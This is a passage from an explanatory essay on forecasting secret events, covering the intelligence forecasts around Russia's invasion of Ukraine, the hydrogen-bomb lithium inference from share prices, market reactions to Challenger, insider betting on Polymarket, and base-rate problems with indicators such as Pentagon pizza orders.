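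Jones argues that the American disclosures delayed the invasion by forcing Moscow to change its plans. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the American side. If the disclosures had persuaded Putin to call off the attack, many people would have concluded that the warnings were false, even if the agencies had interpreted the preparations correctly.

### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

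American forecasts of the war itself were much less accurate. In October 2021 Biden's advisers expected Russian forces to capture Kyiv within a few days. According to Fox News, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in closed hearings in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours, and that Ukraine would probably lose 15,000 troops and Russia 4,000. Other officials told reporters that the capital could fall "within a couple of days" (BusinessLIVE's *Russian forces almost ready for Ukraine invasion, US warns* (2022)). By April Russia was moving its troops away from Kyiv, and Milley told Congress that the war could last for years.

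The agencies may have been misled partly by how much they knew. A stolen war plan shows what the attacker intends, but its timetable is only the attacker's forecast. The Americans' 72-hour estimate matched the time Moscow believed it needed. Spies could confirm that Moscow held this belief, but not that it was correct.

Part of the failure was also in nowcasting, because analysts misjudged how good the two armies already were. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS study by Cohen and O'Brien, says experts "grossly overestimated" Russia's military capabilities and were remarkably certain about it. The historian Hew Strachan examines their assumptions in a foreword reprinted by NIPP (2024), an American defence think tank. On paper Russia had 900,000 active troops, more than four times Ukraine's 209,000. But Russia had only about 175,000 on the border, fewer than Ukraine had in uniform. Analysts also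 gave little weight to morale or to Ukraine's eight years of fighting in the east.

The West already had some of the missing evidence. British officers had been training Ukrainian soldiers for years, but the government filed their reports as records of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. Russia's weaknesses were harder to see. CNAS (2022) lists corruption, falsified reports within the armed forces, and an invasion plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single overall commander. The falsified reports would have misled Russian leaders as well as foreign spies. But the ignorance of Russian commanders and troops, which had puzzled American analysts in February, was a warning that the attack might go badly. The analysts had treated it mainly as evidence about whether Russia would attack.

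Even a perfect assessment of both armies would have left the result uncertain, because the outcome also depended on decisions not yet made, including how Ukrainians would respond once the attack began. American warnings could change it too. Six weeks before the attack, Burns had told Zelensky about the plan to seize Hostomel airport, so anyone forecasting from the Russian plan was assuming a degree of surprise that Washington was trying to remove.

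The forecast may also have influenced the war. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion, because sending weapons seemed pointless if Ukraine would lose before it could use them. If Kyiv had fallen for lack of those weapons, the forecast would have looked correct.

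## What share prices and bets reveal about secret projects

Secret projects can leave traces in prices. Suppose a small mining company's shares trade at $5, and an engineer learns that a secret government order will make them worth $8. The engineer and a few friends buy shares, which pushes the price up. An outsider who has never heard of the order can see the shares rise while those of similar companies stay flat, and guess that some buyers know something the public doesn't.

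Inferring a secret project from a rise in a company's share price is only worthwhile if the project would greatly change the company's profits and the people who know about it are willing to trade. The outsider also has to rule out ordinary reasons for the rise. Economists do this with an *event study*, which compares a share's price around an event with the share prices of similar companies or the whole market.

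### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He and other economists wondered which metal the designers of the hydrogen bomb were using as fuel, and a colleague who knew would not tell them. Alchian looked up the companies that produced the likely metals in a government yearbook and got their share prices from a broker. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply, while the others had not. Alchian circulated a memo, and RAND soon made him withdraw it.

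Alchian was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, which exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT. The government had agreed to start producing the fuel in 1951, so Alchian's inference was a nowcast of a concealed project.

The memorandum is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed it from the daily share prices in the Wall Street Journal.

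| Company | Metal | Return in March 1954 | Return in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | Lithium | 28% | 461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | 64% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | 20% | 62% |
| American Smelting & Refining | Thallium | 15% | 61% |
| Dow Jones index | | 2% | 43% |

Lithium Corporation's shares rose 73% in the two months before the test, from $5.125 to $8.875, and then more than tripled by the end of the year. Newhard concludes that the prices confirm Alchian's result.

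Newhard's price data don't match Alchian's memory, though. Alchian recalled that the price had risen from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memorandum in January, before the test. In the data, the price was $3.50 at its lowest in September 1953 and $5.125 at the end of December. It first passed $13 on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Either the rise that Alchian saw was much smaller than he remembered, or he saw it later. The difference matters because after the test investors could also react to news of it. The price was flat for several days while newspapers called the device "atomic", and it climbed from $10.75 to $13.125 in the nine days after the New York Times reported that it was a hydrogen bomb.

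The secret was also partly public. Popular Science had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to "a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corporation as one of the metal's three producers. The company's shares rose 49% that month. Someone who read the article could have named the metal without looking at share prices. The government still treated the fuel as secret after the test, and refused to tell Japan what was in the fallout that had covered a fishing boat, for fear that the Soviet Union would learn about the lithium.

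Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy the shares. Industry was using more lithium in greases and ceramics, and the company reported in November 1953 that its nine-month profit was almost seven times the previous year's. Newhard argues that no sudden good news about these uses can explain so large a rise. A secret about lithium should also have raised the shares of the two other producers, so they would have been a useful check. Newhard left them out as too diversified or still expanding into the business.

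One of the four metals' companies had to perform best, whatever the fuel was, and a small firm with a single product is more likely than most to be at the top or bottom of any list. Suppose the four metals were equally likely beforehand, and the company linked to the right metal would come top 90% of the time. If Lithium Corporation would also have come top 40% of the time when the fuel was another metal, its lead raises the probability of lithium from 25% to only 43%. If it would have done so only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 86%. The lead was so large that the second case is closer, but American Smelting was a big company in the Dow Jones index, so its shares are a poor guide to how much a small firm's shares normally move.

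The story has also survived because Alchian was right. If another economist had wrongly picked thallium from a similar chart, probably nobody would have kept the chart.

### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. In June a presidential commission blamed the booster rockets' rubber seals, which had stiffened in the cold. Morton Thiokol made the rockets, and its shares had fallen much further on the day of the accident than those of the three other main contractors (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003, *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*).

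| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Fall in share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18% | 11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 12% | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 9% | 2.1% |

The news reached traders at 11:47, and five minutes later the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol because there were too many sell orders. When trading resumed, the shares were down 6%. Rockwell fell 6.1% and Martin Marietta 8.5% at their lowest points, but those two and Lockheed then recovered most of their losses while Thiokol kept falling.

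Some people knew about the problem with the seals. Thiokol had asked a conference of engineers for help with it three months earlier, and on the morning of the launch its own engineers had recommended that NASA postpone because of the cold. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of Thiokol insiders selling shares that day, but junior engineers didn't have to report their trades, so they could have sold without it being recorded. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the accident and the halt avoided losses of about $114,000, a small sum for a secret that cut the company's value by $200 million.

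The economist John Quiggin suggested a more mundane explanation in *Crowds and market caps* (2005). The accident would stop shuttle flights for a long time whatever its cause, and this would hurt a rocket specialist more than three big diversified companies. Maloney and Mulherin had tested a similar idea. They reckon that if the falls had reflected only lost NASA work, Thiokol's shares should have fallen about 4.5%, because NASA's share of its sales was about twice as large as for the other firms. But sales may be a poor guide to profits. If NASA had supplied 18% of Thiokol's sales but 40% of its profits, the same reasoning would predict a fall of about 10%. *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), from the blog Information Transfer Economics, also argues that one shock common to all four firms could have produced the falls, but it relies on the blog's own model of share prices, which assumes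 that faster-growing shares react more strongly.

Maloney and Mulherin add that the $200 million fall was close to what the blame eventually cost Thiokol. The match is rough, because their total for that cost includes $150 million of profit on a later contract that the company stopped bidding for, and part of the fall must have reflected the delay to the shuttle programme.

Traders may also have made a good guess. The boosters were an obvious possible cause of an explosion during launch. One newspaper reported speculation about them the next morning, while another raised concerns about a leak in the fuel tank. A single accident with four companies isn't enough to show whether traders knew the cause or guessed it. Maloney and Mulherin mention earlier research on airline crashes that also found share prices falling for the party at fault. That is a better test because there are many crashes.

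### Bets on secret operations

Share prices can reveal a secret only through its effect on a company's profits. On a *prediction market*, people can bet on the secret operation itself. Polymarket, one of the largest, sells shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 7 cents corresponds to a probability of 7%. A public blockchain records every trade, but not the trader's name.

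According to the indictment described in Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*, a major in the Israeli air force reserves attended a classified briefing in June 2025 on the coming attack on Iran and sent the date to a friend by WhatsApp. The friend bet that Israel would strike before July, won $162,663 and shared the money with the major. The friend also made about $5,000 on a strike in Yemen that September. Israeli prosecutors announced charges against the two on 12 February 2026 and said that police had arrested others, Michigan Public reported. The charges include bribery and, for the friend, aggravated espionage. The published details include no admission or denial from either man.

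The best-documented American case is the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army special forces soldier, helped to plan the operation from about 8 December. He opened a Polymarket account on 26 December, placed about 13 bets on events in Venezuela, and made a profit of about $410,000 on roughly $33,000 staked. Newspapers soon reported the unusual trading, and three days after the capture he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

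Prosecutors charged Van Dyke on 23 April, and he pleaded not guilty. His trial opened in New York on 8 December 2026. According to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026), his lawyer told the jury that Van Dyke had used no secret information and had placed his bets before anyone gave the order to seize Maduro. If the order had not been given, even a planner of the raid was partly forecasting, because he could know that the preparations were real but not that the president would approve the raid.

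The largest reported winnings came from bets placed before the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) found that six new accounts made a total of about $1.2 million by betting that the US would strike by that date. The accounts bought shares for as little as 10 cents, and one placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke.

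Researchers have since searched for such bets across the whole site. Mitts and Ofir counted more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years, with a win rate of almost 70% and total profits of $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets on military and defence questions won 52% of the time, though long shots should by definition usually lose. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study that flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possibly trading on secret information.

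These figures are hard to interpret because any search for suspiciously well-timed bets will also pick up lucky ones, which raises the win rate of the group it finds. The legal question is even harder. *Different Markets* (2026) points out that trading data can't show whether someone got an advantage by breaking a duty. A gambler who studies tanker aircraft on flight-tracking websites may trade much like an officer who has seen the orders.

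### New rules

On 23 March 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading, but I. Nelson Rose, who writes about gambling law, notes that their terms already forbade it. Polymarket had itself flagged Van Dyke's trades to the government. After his arrest, it said that it was increasing its internal monitoring (ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026)). Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* reports that Kalshi gave a five-year suspension and a $784 penalty to a candidate in a Texas primary who had bought less than $100 of contracts on his own race.

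The main legal change so far has been the application of existing law to prediction markets. The Justice Department brought a criminal case against Van Dyke, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, brought a civil one. Meister, Griswold and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, explain in *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* that neither agency had charged anyone with insider trading on a prediction market before. Both also used the "Eddie Murphy rule", a ban on trading with misappropriated government information, for the first time. The rule is nicknamed after the star of a 1983 comedy about a stolen crop report.

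If the rules against trading on secret information work, prices will reflect less of it. *Different Markets* argues that trading on better information usually improves a prediction market's prices, which are all the market produces. But if the public can learn of a coming raid from a price, so can the target.

### One informed person or a crowd

A single person can set the price on a prediction market, even though it looks like the average of many forecasts. Suppose ten people think an event has a 7% chance and an eleventh, who has seen the plans, thinks it has a 95% chance. Their average is 15%. The eleventh person could keep buying until the price was close to 95 cents, or buy quietly and leave it near 7 cents.

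Van Dyke's bets seem to have left the price low. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that, according to the CFTC's complaint, he bought more than 436,000 shares in a bet that Maduro would be removed by the end of January, and made over $404,000 on them. This implies he paid about 7 cents a share on average. Someone watching only the price would have concluded that Maduro would probably not be removed by then.

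An outsider who sees a price jump has to ask who is buying. The buyer might be an officer with a secret, a gambler who believes a rumour or someone trying to mislead others. The CFTC found that the former congressman George Santos had made misleading public statements about his travel plans to move the price of a contract he was trading (Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*). Santos wanted to make money, but a government could manipulate a price to hide the date of an attack, and a sum like Van Dyke's $33,000 would be trivial to it.

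Someone with real inside information can still bet on the wrong date. In early January 2026 the Israeli major allegedly told his friend that a strike on Iran was imminent, and the friend bet that it would happen by the end of the month. The friend cancelled the bet after reading that investigators were looking into such trades. The war began four weeks after that deadline, so the bet would probably have lost.

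Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, examined how well Polymarket prices warned of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. One day before the first news report, the price was at least 50 cents for 56% of the events with a contract then trading. For military strikes, the median price was 32 cents. Prices for a US strike on Iran were misleading in both directions. On 14 January, a contract on a strike by the end of that month cost 78 cents, but no strike came by then. The table shows the price of a contract on a strike by 28 February, which did happen.

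| Time | Price of a US strike by 28 February |
|---|---|
| 30 January | About 60 cents |
| 21 February | 20 cents |
| 27 February | 7 cents |
| 28 February, 71 minutes before the news | 17 cents |

A week before the attack, a bet on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely but not imminent. Fan and colleagues calculate that only about an eighth of the information in such prices was about when an event would happen. Adding data on recent purchases by new, large or previously successful accounts did not improve predictions based on the prices alone, so copying suspected insiders would not have helped.

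Their data also allow a rough calculation of the false-alarm rate. They combined the prices for different deadlines into daily estimates of how likely an event was within a week, and an event did follow within a week of 494 of the 12,573 estimates. With a threshold that caught half of these, 26.5% of the warnings were right, which implies about 930 warnings, about 685 of them false. The false-alarm rate was therefore only about 6% when no event was coming, but almost three-quarters of the warnings were wrong because events are rare.

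### Pizza near the Pentagon

According to a popular claim, pizza shops near the Pentagon get busy late in the evening before a secret military operation, because officials are working through the night. People on social media now check how busy the shops look on online maps. For much the same reason, the KGB's list of warning signs for a nuclear attack included officials working on Sundays.

Officials probably order more food on nights before an operation, but that shows only that the detection rate may be high. A list of operations that followed a busy evening leaves out the busy evenings that no operation followed. Officials also stay late for budgets, exercises and crises that end quietly, and shops fill up for football matches.

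In an invented example, someone watches five shops, each unusually busy on 5% of ordinary nights, independently of the others. At least one shop will be busy on about 23% of ordinary nights, or more than 80 times a year. If there are four secret operations a year and a surge comes before 80% of them, about 3 of the year's 85 or so warnings will be right, or 4%. Watching a single shop with the same detection rate would cut the false alarms to about 18 a year and raise the share of correct warnings to 15%. Waiting for all five shops to be busy at once would help less than the assumption of independence implies, because a big match fills them all.

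An observer could easily measure the real rate by deciding in advance what counts as busy, recording every night for a year whether it was busy before seeing the news, and then counting. The rate might not hold for long once people took the indicator seriously, because officials could eat in the building and anyone with a few hundred dollars could order 30 pizzas on a quiet night.
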